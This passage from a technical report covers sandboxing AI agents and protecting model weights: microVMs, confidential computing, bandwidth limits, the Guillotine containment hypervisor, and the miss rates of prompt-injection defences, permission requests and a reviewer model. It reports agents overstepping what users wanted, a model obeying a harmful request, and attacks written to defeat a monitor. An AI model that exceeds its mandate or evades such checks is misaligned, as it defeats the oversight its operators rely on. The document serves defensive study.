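4. Firecracker, an ordinary program on the host, reads the data from a disk image and places it in the guest's memory.

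A flaw in the guest's kernel can give an attacker control of the whole guest, but the attacker needs another flaw, in Firecracker, KVM or the processor, to reach the host. Firecracker's developers kept it small to make flaws in it less likely. It has about 85,000 lines of code, and its website lists only five emulated devices. Andronchik and Lokhmakov recorded the system calls Firecracker made to the host while the guest ran an `echo` command and then a Python script that loads two large data libraries. They ran each test 100 times. Firecracker made 13 different system calls in each test, while the container they tested made 57 with `echo` and 62 with the Python script.

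Firecracker also runs inside its own sandbox. A seccomp filter limits it to 55 system calls, and a helper program called the jailer can confine it with namespaces and cgroups. An attacker who takes over Firecracker still has to get past these limits, which the host's kernel enforces.

### WebAssembly and chosen functions

WebAssembly is a compact instruction format, first designed for web browsers, that compilers can produce from languages such as C and Rust. A program called a runtime translates a WebAssembly module into instructions for the processor. The runtime gives the module its own block of memory and keeps every memory access inside it. The format has no instruction for making a system call, so a module can affect anything outside its memory only by calling functions the runtime gives it.

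Suppose an agent writes a module that adds up the figures in a spreadsheet. The developer could give the module only two functions, one that returns the spreadsheet's contents and one that accepts a total. The module would then be unable to read a private key or contact a server, because neither function does that. A standard set of functions called WASI covers common needs such as file access, which the developer can restrict to particular folders.

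The functions run outside the module with the runtime's own rights, so the protection depends on how much they let the module do. If the developer supplies one that runs shell commands, the module can do whatever the shell can. A flaw in the runtime's translation can also let the module reach memory outside its block. The host's kernel still enforces any limits on the runtime itself, which usually runs as a normal process.

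The main obstacle to running coding agents in WebAssembly is compatibility. `npm test` needs to be able to start other programs, load compiled libraries and make ordinary Linux system calls, so it cannot run unchanged in a module. WebAssembly works better for small tools with known inputs and outputs, or for interpreters already compiled to it.

### Start-up time, memory and compatibility

The table combines Firecracker's own figures with Wang and Zheng's measured time for Docker and their rougher one for gVisor.

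| | Docker container | gVisor | Firecracker microVM | WebAssembly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | About 260 ms | About 200 ms | Under 125 ms | Very short for a module compiled in advance |
| Extra memory | Little, since it shares the kernel | The Sentry | Under 5 MiB on the host, plus the guest's kernel | The runtime and the module's block |
| Runs | Nearly all Linux software | Most Linux software | Nearly all Linux software, but graphics processors are harder to use | Programs compiled for it |
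| Code that must hold | The host's whole kernel and the container software | The Sentry and the part of the host's kernel it can reach | Firecracker, KVM and the part of the host's kernel Firecracker can reach | The runtime, the functions it hands over and the part of the host's kernel they reach |

All four also depend on the processor. The start-up times are not directly comparable, because Docker's figure includes the work of its management software, while Firecracker's covers only booting a machine whose disk image is ready. They still show that a separate kernel need not add much delay. InfoQ (2026) reported that conventional virtual machines take minutes to start.

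Restoring a snapshot can make start-up even faster. The provider starts a virtual machine once, saves its memory to disk, and loads that copy for each new session. Amazon Web Services (AWS) introduced a service that does this, Lambda MicroVMs, in June 2026. AWS's *Run isolated sandboxes with full lifecycle control* describes it as a way to run code from users or AI. In one arrangement, Anthropic hosts the agent loop and the model while the customer's MicroVM runs the tool calls. AWS's *Using Lambda MicroVMs as a sandbox for Claude Managed Agents* gives a start-up time below one second and a maximum life of eight hours. Machines restored from the same snapshot begin with identical memory, so each needs fresh random numbers before it creates any encryption keys.

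Memory is a bigger problem than the 5 MiB suggests, because someone has to decide how much each guest may use. Among the products that Andronchik and Lokhmakov tested, e2b gave its Firecracker guests about half a gigabyte by default, and arrakis, which uses Cloud Hypervisor instead, gave its guests about 19 GB. The pydicom task in Zheng and colleagues' measurements peaked at 4,060 MB, so it would fail in the e2b guest. The arrakis guest has ample room, but the host cannot easily recover memory the guest has used and no longer needs. Only the guest's kernel tracks which of its pages are free, so the guest has to hand them back.

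According to Firecracker, a Lambda MicroVM can grow to four times its baseline size during a peak and has no compute charges while suspended. If memory grows in the same proportion, the pydicom task needs a baseline of about 1,015 MB, nearly four times its average use. This still wastes less memory than reserving enough for the full peak.

With two kernels, the host can cap the memory of the whole virtual machine with a cgroup, and the guest's kernel can cap the memory of each command. If an attacker takes over the guest's kernel, the limits on single commands are gone, but the virtual machine's cap remains.

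A separate kernel also hides more of the host. Andronchik and Lokhmakov ran 28 checks for host details that a program inside the sandbox could read. Two microVM products exposed none, arrakis exposed the processor's model, and gVisor exposed the host's total memory and a hardware product name. The container product, daytona, exposed ten details, including the host's disk serial numbers.

### The virtual machine in Claude Cowork

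Cowork is meant for office workers, many of whom cannot judge whether a shell command is safe. Anthropic therefore wanted a limit that is always on and does not depend on the user's approval. Cowork runs a virtual machine, using Apple's Virtualization framework on macOS and Microsoft's equivalent on Windows. The virtual machine has its own Linux kernel, filesystem and list of processes. It receives only two folders from the host: the work folder the user selected and the `.claude` folder, which holds settings and other state for the agent.

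For each shared folder, Cowork can allow reading only, reading and writing, or reading and writing without deleting. Companies can also restrict which folders their employees may share. Comparing the text of two paths is not enough to check whether a file is in a permitted folder, because the folder can contain symbolic links, which are files that point to other locations. Anthropic warns that the check has to follow any links first and then test the resulting path, or a link could lead to a file outside the folder.

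If hostile code takes over the guest's kernel, it can read and change everything inside the virtual machine, and do whatever the shared folders allow. Only the two isolation mechanisms outside that kernel would still work, which is why Anthropic deliberately keeps the four inside it minimal. Anthropic's product comparison lists the hypervisor boundary and vsock, a direct channel between a virtual machine and its host, as the protections for the shared folder. The hypervisor would still keep the guest out of the host's memory, and the guest still could not reach folders the host had never shared or the user's main credentials, which stay in the host's keychain.

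Anthropic moved the agent loop to the host, so when the virtual machine fails to start, Claude can still respond and help the user fix the problem. Anthropic also moved local Model Context Protocol servers out of the virtual machine because they were hard to audit there, updates to the virtual machine broke their dependencies, and some needed to work with a database or another program on the host.

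These moves changed what the virtual machine protects. According to Anthropic's current guide for administrators, the host-side loop reads and writes files in connected folders and fetches web pages. Permission checks in the application limit these actions, while the virtual machine confines shell commands and code that Claude writes. Someone who asks Claude to edit a document may therefore be relying only on the application's checks. The guide covers existing desktop installations, and on Anthropic's Pro and Max plans it applies only to tasks started on the device before October 6, 2026.

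A virtual machine also keeps a company's security software from observing what happens inside.

### AWS Nitro Sandboxes

Companies that run agents in the cloud often use Kubernetes, which groups containers into units called pods. All the pods on a server normally share its kernel. Kata Containers, an open-source project, gives each pod its own small virtual machine. But according to The Stack, using it with Amazon's Kubernetes service, EKS, means renting whole physical servers.

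AWS introduced its own version, Nitro Sandboxes, on November 9, 2026 (Cross, *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Give AI Agents Hardware Isolation*, 2026). AWS describes it as a building block of EC2, its server rental service, that puts a hardware-isolated virtual machine around each container, pod or task. Each workload runs in a Firecracker microVM with its own kernel (InfoQ, *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Put Each EKS Pod in its Own MicroVM*, 2026). A Kubernetes user turns this on with a single field, `runtimeClassName`, and pays only the usual price of the server.

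The service builds on the Nitro System, which moves much of a hypervisor's work, such as storage and networking, to dedicated hardware and software. AWS promises that its own operators have no access to the customer's workload. A confidential mode adds cryptographic attestation, in which the system produces signed evidence of which code is running. AWS's key service releases a decryption key only if that evidence matches what the customer expects, so a modified sandbox cannot decrypt the data.

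AWS advertises near-native performance, but InfoQ reports three restrictions: a server can hold at most five sandboxes per virtual processor, sandboxes cannot use a graphics processor directly, and servers whose cores each run two threads provide only half their computing power. The last restriction would make sense as a defence against side channels, which leak data through shared hardware, for example by small differences in timing. AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* sets a general rule that different customers' virtual machines never share a core's threads or its closest caches, and leaving one thread of each core idle would give sandboxes similar protection.

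For agents that mostly wait for a model, the limit of five sandboxes per virtual processor may matter more than processor speed. A server with 24 virtual processors could hold 120 sandboxes, while by Zheng and colleagues' figures, 24 full cores could serve about 180 agents. Anyone who needs a graphics processor will need a different system. Docker's sandboxes can assign an NVIDIA card to a virtual machine on some Linux hosts, but this feature is still experimental.

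### Flaws in the isolating software

Hypervisors and the Sentry can have flaws of their own. Two Firecracker flaws that could let a guest affect the host were published in 2026. Andronchik and Lokhmakov had begun their study assuming that there were no published flaws of this kind in Firecracker. One allowed a write outside the intended memory of a virtual device, and the other, in the jailer, could let an attacker overwrite a file on the host. Cloud Hypervisor had its first such flaw in May 2026. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found no demonstration of a complete host takeover using either Firecracker flaw, but both flaws crossed the boundary that a microVM is supposed to provide.

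Over the same two years, the researchers counted four flaws in runc, the program that starts most containers, and classed all four as escapes. They counted three in gVisor, none of them an escape. These numbers are too small to rank the programs, and a high count can mean that more people looked for flaws. libkrun, the engine used by the product microsandbox, had no published flaws, but Andronchik and Lokhmakov did not count this in its favour because they also found no public testing programme or academic study of it.

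Fuzzing tests a program by feeding it huge numbers of unusual inputs to try to make it fail. gVisor has continuous fuzzing with public results. Cloud Hypervisor has 18 fuzzing programs, including one for the virtual disk that contained the 2026 flaw. But the project's automatic checks only compiled these programs and never ran them, and an outside security researcher found the flaw by hand. Firecracker's public repository contains no fuzzer, although AWS may well run one privately.

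A product's settings can also undo the protection its engine provides. daytona ran its containers in Docker's privileged mode, which switches off the standard seccomp filter and other protections, so its poor results make ordinary containers look weaker than they are. By default, arrakis let programs inside a guest access an interface for starting their own virtual machines, which gives hostile code much more to attack.

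A microVM is still software, so it does not provide certainty. But it greatly reduces the code that hostile programs can reach directly, and an attacker usually has to combine several flaws to escape it, whereas one might be enough to escape a container. Its security also depends a good deal on whether the people running it install fixes. Formally verified kernels, whose designers prove mathematically that the code meets its specification, and Guillotine, a proposed hypervisor for dangerous models, aim for stronger assurance.

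### How long fixes take to reach users

Andronchik and Lokhmakov distinguished the time an engine's developers take to release a fix from the time a product built on that engine takes to adopt it, two delays that people often confuse. For the engines, they compared the date of each security announcement with that of the first release containing the fix. For the products, they read each product's public source code to find which engine version it installs by default, and counted the days since that version last changed.

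The developers of Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor released every fix on the day they announced the flaw. They hold back the announcement until the fix is ready, so the timing reveals little about how fast they work. gVisor's developers release fixes first and publish CVE entries much later. The researchers traced four gVisor flaws made public since 2023 to the code changes that fixed them, and found that the fixed releases had come out 165, 370, 445 and 458 days before the CVE entries.

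The delays in the products were far longer than those in the engines. This was the position in May 2026:

| Product | Engine | State of the engine |
|---|---|---|
| arrakis | Cloud Hypervisor | Same version for 471 days, 12 releases behind |
| e2b, run by the customer | Firecracker | Same version for 399 days |
| e2b, run by the company | Firecracker | Version not public |
| microsandbox | libkrun | Updated every one to three months |
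| gVisor | gVisor | Current |
| daytona | runc | Current, through Docker |

arrakis had gone without the fix for one serious Cloud Hypervisor flaw for at least 90 days, and without the fix for the possible escape for a week. e2b's default version lacked the fix for the Firecracker memory flaw 44 days after its release. The 399-day figure needs caution, because Andronchik and Lokhmakov date e2b's choice of Firecracker 1.14.1 to April 2025, which looks too early for that version to have existed. The 44 days do not depend on that date.

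daytona, with the weakest isolation in the group, had all the current fixes, because its normal installation uses the version of runc that comes with Docker. A user who instead installed runc from Ubuntu 24.04's standard package would have missed fixes for three escape flaws published in November 2025, since Ubuntu judged the changes too intrusive to add to its older version. Andronchik and Lokhmakov conclude that the type of isolation does not predict how quickly fixes arrive. Their method captures defaults on one date, and customers can choose a newer engine themselves, but only if they know that they need to.

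In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, that two OpenAI models carried out original security research while compromising a simulated company network. If models can find flaws easily, attackers need less time to discover one or to work out which flaw a published fix repairs. A delay of 471 days is then much more dangerous than when this work took scarce experts weeks.

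gVisor's habit of fixing first helps users who always run the latest release. For users who stay on an old version it creates a hidden risk, because the fix is public in the source code while a scanner that searches for CVE entries reports nothing wrong. Waiting for a CVE entry before updating would have left such a user exposed for more than a year in three of the four cases.

Short-lived sandboxes make faster updates practical, because a provider can start each new session on the latest engine and let existing sessions finish on the old one. With microVMs, the provider also has to update the guest's kernel, which comes from a separate image and does not change when the host or Firecracker is updated. The provider has to replace old snapshots too, because a machine restored from one starts with the old kernel already in memory.

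## Isolating the machine that runs the model

Running `npm test` in a virtual machine confines the command but not the model that proposed it, which usually runs on a server in a data centre. The most valuable thing on that server is the model's weights, the numbers set by training that determine how the model behaves. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) points out that a thief who copies the weights can run the model elsewhere, without the owner's monitoring or safeguards.

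Such a server has ordinary processors, which handle requests, and graphics processors (GPUs), which do most of the arithmetic. Its operator can limit four things:

- how much GPU memory and time each job gets
- which devices a job can use, and which parts of memory those devices can reach
- how much data leaves the server
- who may load, copy or change the model

Devices need limits of their own because GPUs and network cards can write to the server's memory without going through the processor. A component called an IOMMU confines each device to the memory the kernel or hypervisor assigns to it.

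Anthropic requires employees who want access to model weights to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The approval expires after a set time. According to Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, users of privileged cloud accounts must also log in again every hour. Operations on sensitive resources fail if they come from outside approved network locations, so stolen credentials should be useless on an attacker's own machines.

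### Dividing a GPU between jobs

Since version 6.14, Linux has had a cgroup controller called `dmem` that can limit a group's GPU memory, but it works only with drivers that support it and does not divide the GPU's time. The simplest way to divide the time is to let programs take turns. This reserves no memory, so without a separate limit one program can take memory that another needs. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature divides some data-centre GPUs into as many as seven parts, each with its own computing units and its own share of memory and cache. This protects customers who share a GPU from one another, but not from the server's operator, who controls the partitions.

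Partitioning is mainly useful for small models. The largest have between hundreds of billions and a few trillion parameters, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025). At one byte each, a trillion parameters take up one terabyte, which requires at least 13 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each. Because a model of that size occupies whole GPUs, its owner worries less about other users of the same chip than about whoever runs the servers.

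### Encrypted execution and attestation

A kernel or hypervisor can normally read the memory of everything it runs, so a company that rents servers for its model has to trust the cloud provider. Confidential computing removes much of the need for that trust. The processor creates a trusted execution environment, an area whose memory even the host's kernel cannot read. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP do this for whole virtual machines. The hardware encrypts each virtual machine's memory, and debugging features that could reveal what happens inside are turned off.

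Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe three parties with different interests. The model's owner wants to hide the weights from the users and the provider. Users want to hide their prompts and the answers from the provider and the model's owner. The provider wants to assure the owner and the users that it cannot see the weights or the users' data. A system can protect the weights, the users' data or both, and each option needs its own design.

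The weights also have to reach the GPUs, so protecting the processor's memory is not enough. Some GPUs, such as NVIDIA's H100, have their own protected environment. In one arrangement, only the GPU can obtain the decryption key, and programs on the processor pass along encrypted data they cannot read. In another, a protected environment on the processor decrypts the data and encrypts it again for the GPU, so both environments have to be secure. If a GPU has no protected environment, the processor's can be extended to include it.

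Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave the connections between GPUs out of their analysis. This is a significant omission for the largest models, which must constantly send intermediate results between GPUs.

Encryption helps only if the weights go to the right software. Remote attestation lets a machine prove to a distant party which software it is running. A model's owner could use it like this:

1. While the server starts, its hardware records a fingerprint of each piece of software that loads, from the startup code to the program that runs the model.
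2. The hardware signs the fingerprints with a private key that never leaves it.
3. The owner's key service checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with those of the approved software.
4. If they match, the service releases the key to the weights, and only the protected environment can use it.

Attestation lets people check that a machine is running the approved software before they send it weights or data. It does not show that the software is free of flaws, since a program that leaks data also has a valid fingerprint. Someone has to examine the code first, and users who cannot do so have to trust the model's owner or an auditor. Everyone also has to trust the hardware maker to keep its signing keys secret.

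The model's owner can use the same mechanism to protect the weights from its own staff. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that the weights of models with dangerous capabilities could stay inside protected environments from the start of training, so that even the owner never has direct access to them. The research organisation RAND defines five security levels for weights and strongly recommends confidential computing, where it is available, for the highest two.

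### Why confidentiality does not restrain a model

Confidential computing protects a workload from its host. Limiting an agent usually requires the opposite, protecting the host and the outside world from the workload. A model in a trusted execution environment can still generate a command that deletes a database, and if it has a network connection, the encryption does not restrict where the data goes. In AWS's Nitro Sandboxes, for example, the virtual machine enforces the limits, while the confidential mode hides the machine's contents.

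Confidentiality can make oversight harder, because a host that cannot read the model's memory cannot check it for signs of misbehaviour. Any program that monitors prompts and answers has to run inside the protected environment or receive data from it, and users must also trust that program. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a forum post about systems that Apple, Google and Meta already run, lists abuse monitoring among the things users still have to trust, along with the hardware's maker and outside network operators.

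Attestation can indirectly help restrain a model. If the approved software includes a monitor or a limit on outputs to restrain the model, attestation lets an outside party verify that the server is running that version.

### Outbound bandwidth as protection for weights

An attacker who has broken into the server still has to move the weights out of it, and the weights are very large. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced preliminary limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights, a measure it considered more experimental than the others it announced. The limits are meant to slow theft enough for someone to notice and stop it, even when the attacker controls much of the system.

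The time needed is the amount of data divided by the rate. One terabyte is a trillion bytes, so at 10 MB per second it takes 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. At 1 MB per second it takes about 12 days. These figures assume that the thief gets the whole allowance:

| What leaves the server | At 10 MB per second | At 1 MB per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 TB by one route | 28 hours | 12 days |
| 3 TB by one route | 3.5 days | 35 days |
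| 1 TB compressed to a quarter of its size | 7 hours | 3 days |
| 1 TB by ten routes, each with its own limit | 3 hours | 28 hours |
| Compressed to a quarter, by ten routes | 42 minutes | 7 hours |

Anthropic describes its weights as "multi-terabyte", which lengthens the estimated time needed to steal them, but compression shortens it. A thief can compress weights more than a company serving customers could, because the thief can accept a slightly damaged copy or one that takes a lot of computing to unpack. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) therefore proposes making weights harder to compress, among other defences. A limit on each server or connection does little if the attacker can use many of them, so the limit has to apply to their combined traffic. An employee who carries the weights out on a disk avoids the network limit.

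A limit on the rate also does not limit the total. At 1 MB per second, 31 TB can leave in a year, so the limit only delays a theft, and the operator needs a way to detect it before it is complete. A thief who uses a tenth of the allowance needs ten times as long, but the transfers are harder to distinguish from normal traffic. A cap on the total number of bytes is stronger. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can steal more than 10 GB of anything, whatever the method.

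Legitimate answers have to fit under the same cap. A service that produces a million tokens a second, at about four bytes each, needs 4 MB per second, which is enough to send out a terabyte of weights in under three days. Text usually compresses much better than weights. If the service compresses its answers to a quarter of their size, it can lower the cap to 1 MB per second, and the uncompressed weights would take about 12 days.

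*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests that the most capable models should only answer questions from a weaker model, with a strict limit on how many bits they can send, while the weaker model writes the full text for the user. If each exchange released ten bits, it would take 800 billion exchanges to get one terabyte out. Quality would probably suffer, because long answers would depend heavily on how well the weaker model writes and which questions it asks.

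Another defence is to check the contents of outgoing data. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) combines limits on volume with checks that the server's outputs came from the model. It also recommends allowing a message out only in reply to an incoming request, so that malware on the server cannot start a transfer. Models normally choose among likely words partly at random, so an attacker could still hide some data in those choices, but far less than in an unchecked file.

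Anthropic has built a prototype of such a check. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, updated in October 2026, the prototype works on the systems that serve customers and tests whether outputs come from a particular set of weights. While building it, the company began cryptographically signing all its internal token traffic, and this caught one rare, harmless fault.

The strictest limit on outbound data is an air gap, meaning no connection to outside networks. Anthropic said in 2025 that it might eventually have to keep weights on air-gapped networks. By May 2026 it doubted that this would be feasible within one or two years. In October it reported that it had built prototype isolated environments to measure how much isolation would slow its work, and planned to run some inference systems in such environments soon. The prototypes did not include comparable physical security.

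OpenAI tightened its controls in August 2026, when it could not rule out that its model Astra had critical hacking abilities. It introduced isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger encryption of weights. It also paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

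Anthropic's standard covers criminal groups, activists and corporate spies, but not governments that target the company with new methods or insiders who already have access to weights. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) cites Anthropic as saying that no leading AI developer can yet withstand such attackers. The public version of Anthropic's report lists ten controls on weights, including the bandwidth limits, but removes its caveats on six without identifying which, so outsiders cannot tell how complete the limits are.

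### Guillotine, a hypervisor for a hostile model

Bandwidth limits are mostly meant to stop a person from stealing the model. *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) instead treats the model itself as the attacker. It proposes a hypervisor for models that might try to study their own isolation and escape from it. The paper presents only a design, with no prototype or measurements.

An ordinary hypervisor runs on the same processor cores as its guests, which can sometimes learn about it through side channels. Guillotine would reserve some cores for the model's code and others for the hypervisor, and give each group its own memory. No wiring leads from the model cores to the hypervisor's memory, but a hypervisor core can pause a model core or switch it off, and can read and change its memory.

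Guillotine hides the host from the workload and opens the workload to inspection, which is almost the reverse of confidential computing, where the workload is hidden from its host.

A model core cannot operate a device directly. It has to use a port, a permission to use one particular device, which the hypervisor grants. To send a network message, for example:

1. The model core writes its request in a small area of shared memory and signals a hypervisor core.
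2. The hypervisor core examines the request and can record it.
3. If the request is acceptable, the hypervisor core operates the network card itself.
4. It puts the result in the shared memory and signals the model core.

The hardware limits how often model cores can send signals, so they cannot keep the hypervisor too busy to supervise them.

The hypervisor also configures the model cores so that they cannot create new executable memory or alter existing code. This is meant to stop a model from improving itself by adding code while it runs. The restriction covers only processor instructions, so a system that includes an interpreter could still run new scripts, which the interpreter reads as data. Some software for running models also generates processor instructions while it runs, and would have to be changed.

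If the model appears to misbehave, Guillotine can move it through six levels of isolation:

| Level | Effect |
|---|---|
| Standard | The model uses its ports under the normal rules |
| Probation | Guillotine restricts inputs or outputs, or records more |
| Severed | The model has no ports, but administrators can still examine its memory |
| Offline | All cores lose power, and cables disconnect reversibly |
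| Decapitation | The cables are physically damaged and need replacing |
| Immolation | Fire, flooding or other means destroy the equipment |

The hypervisor can make isolation stricter by itself but cannot relax it. Relaxing it requires five of seven human administrators to agree, while any three can order a stricter level. Three honest administrators can therefore block any relaxation and shut the model down, even if the model has deceived the other four. But as the rules stand, three mistaken or malicious administrators could also order the equipment destroyed. The hypervisor and the administrators' console exchange regular signals, and if these stop, the system goes offline. This is safe, but a simple fault could interrupt a service that many people depend on.

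Mickens and colleagues accept that Guillotine would make models more expensive to run, but they do not estimate by how much. A large model runs mostly on GPUs, which Guillotine treats as devices behind ports, so every request to a GPU would have to pass through a hypervisor core. A prototype is needed to test whether this slows the model badly. Mickens and colleagues hope that governments will require the riskiest models to run on systems like Guillotine, and they suggest reducing the legal liability of companies that use such systems.

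The design also needs new processors to provide separate memory and one-way control between cores. Other parts resemble AWS's Nitro System, which already moves much of a hypervisor's work to dedicated hardware. The industry has shown some interest in hardware safety features. TechRadar's *The models are really devious* reports that OpenAI's head of hardware wants real-time kill switches in AI clusters, along with sensors for abnormal behaviour.

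The weakest part of Guillotine is the detector that decides whether a model is misbehaving. Guillotine sends it data and acts on its decisions, but Mickens and colleagues treat the detector as a black box. They mention filters on prompts and answers, and tools that watch for dangerous patterns inside the model, as candidates but don't choose one. If the detector misses something, the model stays at the standard level, where only the fixed rules on ports and memory restrain it. A harmful tool call may look like any other text as it leaves through an approved port, and the harness that receives it runs on another machine.

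### What the seL4 proofs establish

Mickens and colleagues want a formally verified hypervisor for Guillotine, one with a mathematical proof of correctness. The best-known precedent is seL4, a small kernel that can also act as a hypervisor. Its developers completed the main proof in 2009, when seL4 had about 8,700 lines of C. Linux today has tens of millions. seL4 is small because it handles only basic tasks, such as managing memory, scheduling and passing messages between programs, and leaves file systems and most device drivers to ordinary programs outside the kernel.

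The proof shows that the kernel's C code never does anything its specification rules out. The specification is a precise mathematical description of how the kernel should respond to every request. The proof excludes whole classes of flaws, including writing past the end of a memory block and crashing on unexpected input. Testing can find such flaws but cannot show that none remain. Later proofs established that the specification itself enforces access rights, so a program cannot change data without permission. For some processors, the developers also showed that the compiled kernel matches the C code.

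seL4 comes much closer than Linux to meeting Anderson's third requirement, that a security mechanism be small enough to analyse completely. But its proofs have assumptions. The original one assumed that the compiler, the startup code, some 600 lines of assembly code and the hardware all worked correctly, and it covered only a single processor core. The proofs do not rule out leaks through timing. Devices that write directly to memory have to be trustworthy or confined by an IOMMU, which is an important condition on a server full of GPUs.

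The proofs also cover only the kernel. If seL4 runs Linux in a virtual machine, they cover the boundary around that machine but not the rules that Linux enforces inside it. A network driver outside the kernel cannot break seL4's memory protection, but a flaw in the driver can still leak the weights if the driver has permission to read them. Guillotine's detector would also lack a proof, since nobody has a mathematical specification of misbehaviour to check it against.

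The 2009 proof took about 20 person-years, and changing a verified kernel means updating its proof. AI could reduce this work considerably. A separate checking program accepts a proof only if every step is valid, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it. People would still have to read the specification carefully. If it leaves out a requirement, such as a cap on the bytes that may leave through a port, the code can match it and still let the weights out.

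## How enforced limits compare with prompts, permission requests and tool-call checks

Limits in kernels, proxies and hypervisors take work to configure, and they block some harmless commands along with harmful ones. A developer could instead write the rules in the prompt, approve each command by hand, or have a program check every tool call. The case for enforcing limits below the application has three premises and a conclusion:

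1. A model follows its instructions only with some probability.
2. A check on tool calls covers the request, but not everything that the program it starts then does.
3. A program needs the kernel to open a file, make a network connection or start another process, so the kernel can check each of these operations.
4. Limits that must always hold therefore belong in the kernel, or in a hypervisor or proxy that the program cannot avoid.

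The premises are broadly right, but each needs a qualification, and the conclusion applies to fewer limits than it first appears to.

### How reliably models follow instructions

Pirch and colleagues studied four assistants in the style of OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent. All four put trusted instructions, including any security guidance, into the same context as untrusted data, so text the model reads later can override the guidance.

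Models have nevertheless become good at resisting prompt injection. In its May 2026 article on containment, Anthropic reports that about 0.1% of attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on a single attempt in a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. The rate rose to 5 to 6% when the attacker could make 100 attempts and adapt them. Repeated attempts alone could explain the increase, because an attack with a 0.1% chance of success would succeed at least once in 100 independent attempts about 9.5% of the time. Even at 0.1%, a hostile web page read by 100,000 agents would hijack about 100 of them.

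Newer models do better still. In July 2026, Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each against several models. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that an average of 0.09% of attempts succeeded against its latest models with permission checks switched off, and none succeeded when a second model reviewed each action. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex, 19% of attempts succeeded with full access and 5.8% with Codex's automatic reviewer, which OpenAI has since updated. Trajectory Labs had tuned the attacks against the older Opus 4.7, so attacks designed for the tested models might succeed more often. Even if no attack succeeds in 720 attempts, the true success rate could be as high as about 0.4%.

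These tests do not cover harmful requests that come through the user. In Anthropic's internal exercise, Claude carried out one such request in 24 of 25 runs. The exercise used a single prompt, so the result is weak evidence about other requests, but it shows that the first premise is too narrow, because a rule in a prompt can also fail when the model obeys somebody it should have refused. Claude was following its instructions, and Anthropic remarks that a human contractor would have done the same.

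### Permission requests and approval fatigue

If the model is unreliable, a person can check its requests. Claude Code originally let the model read files freely but asked the user before it wrote a file, ran a shell command or used the network. Within weeks Anthropic noticed that people who see many requests stop reading them closely, which is called approval fatigue.

The best-known figure comes from the usage data that Claude Code sends to Anthropic, which reported in May 2026 that users approved about 93% of permission requests. By August the figure was 97%. Most requests are harmless and even a perfect reviewer would approve most of them, so a high approval rate alone does not show carelessness. It is more telling that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. A quarter of interactive sessions also start in the mode that skips permission requests.

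A controlled study provides stronger evidence. A research company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% among testers who saw the command early in a session and about 5% among those who had already answered 50 or more requests. However, Anthropic published the study to justify replacing the requests. The testers also had none of their own files at stake, so developers working on their own projects may be more careful. Still, the decline in refusals over a session is consistent with approval fatigue.

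Permission requests can also mislead the person who reads them. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026), a proposed specification for checking agents' actions, cites research in which attackers forged approval requests or made the displayed action differ from the one that ran.

A sandbox reduces the number of permission requests because a command that cannot leave its limits needs no approval. Anthropic reports that sandboxing cut these requests by 84% in its internal use of Claude Code. The figure doesn't measure how much harm sandboxing prevents, but if people pay less attention with each request, they are likely to judge the remaining ones more carefully.

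Experienced users let Claude Code approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users do, but they interrupt it more often when it goes off course. Interrupting works only if they notice the problem in time, which gets harder as agents write longer commands and work in teams.

### A second model as reviewer

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model reviews the agent's actions. Anthropic made this mode the default on most of its subscription plans for Claude Code in August 2026. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the original design. The agent can read files, and edit files inside the project, without review. For most other actions, including shell commands, the reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot talk the reviewer into a bad decision. It also removes the results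 of earlier tool calls, because injected text usually arrives in them.

The review has two stages. A quick yes-or-no check flags suspicious actions, and the reviewer then reasons at length about only those. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the quick check alone would block 8.5% of harmless actions, and adding the second stage reduces this to 0.4%. But the second stage also lets more dangerous actions through.

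The widely quoted figure that auto mode catches 83% of overeager actions comes from a test on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. Auto mode's reviewer missed 17% of them, about nine cases. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the test leaves out overreach that nobody noticed. On 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, the reviewer missed 5.7%.

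In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. For example, a user who writes "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the branch's history. Anthropic tried changing the reviewer's instructions, but every change it tried did more harm than good.

Later results favour the reviewer over the average person. In the study with 1,053 testers, the reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and its performance did not decline during a session. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. That comparison is weaker evidence, because people choose the mode themselves and may choose differently for risky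 work. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote attacks to defeat the reviewer, which still missed 7% of them after Anthropic had strengthened it.

A reviewer is therefore a good replacement for a user who approves commands carelessly, but a doubtful one for an expert who reads every command. Anthropic describes auto mode as one layer inside a sandbox, not a substitute for one.

### What a tool call reveals

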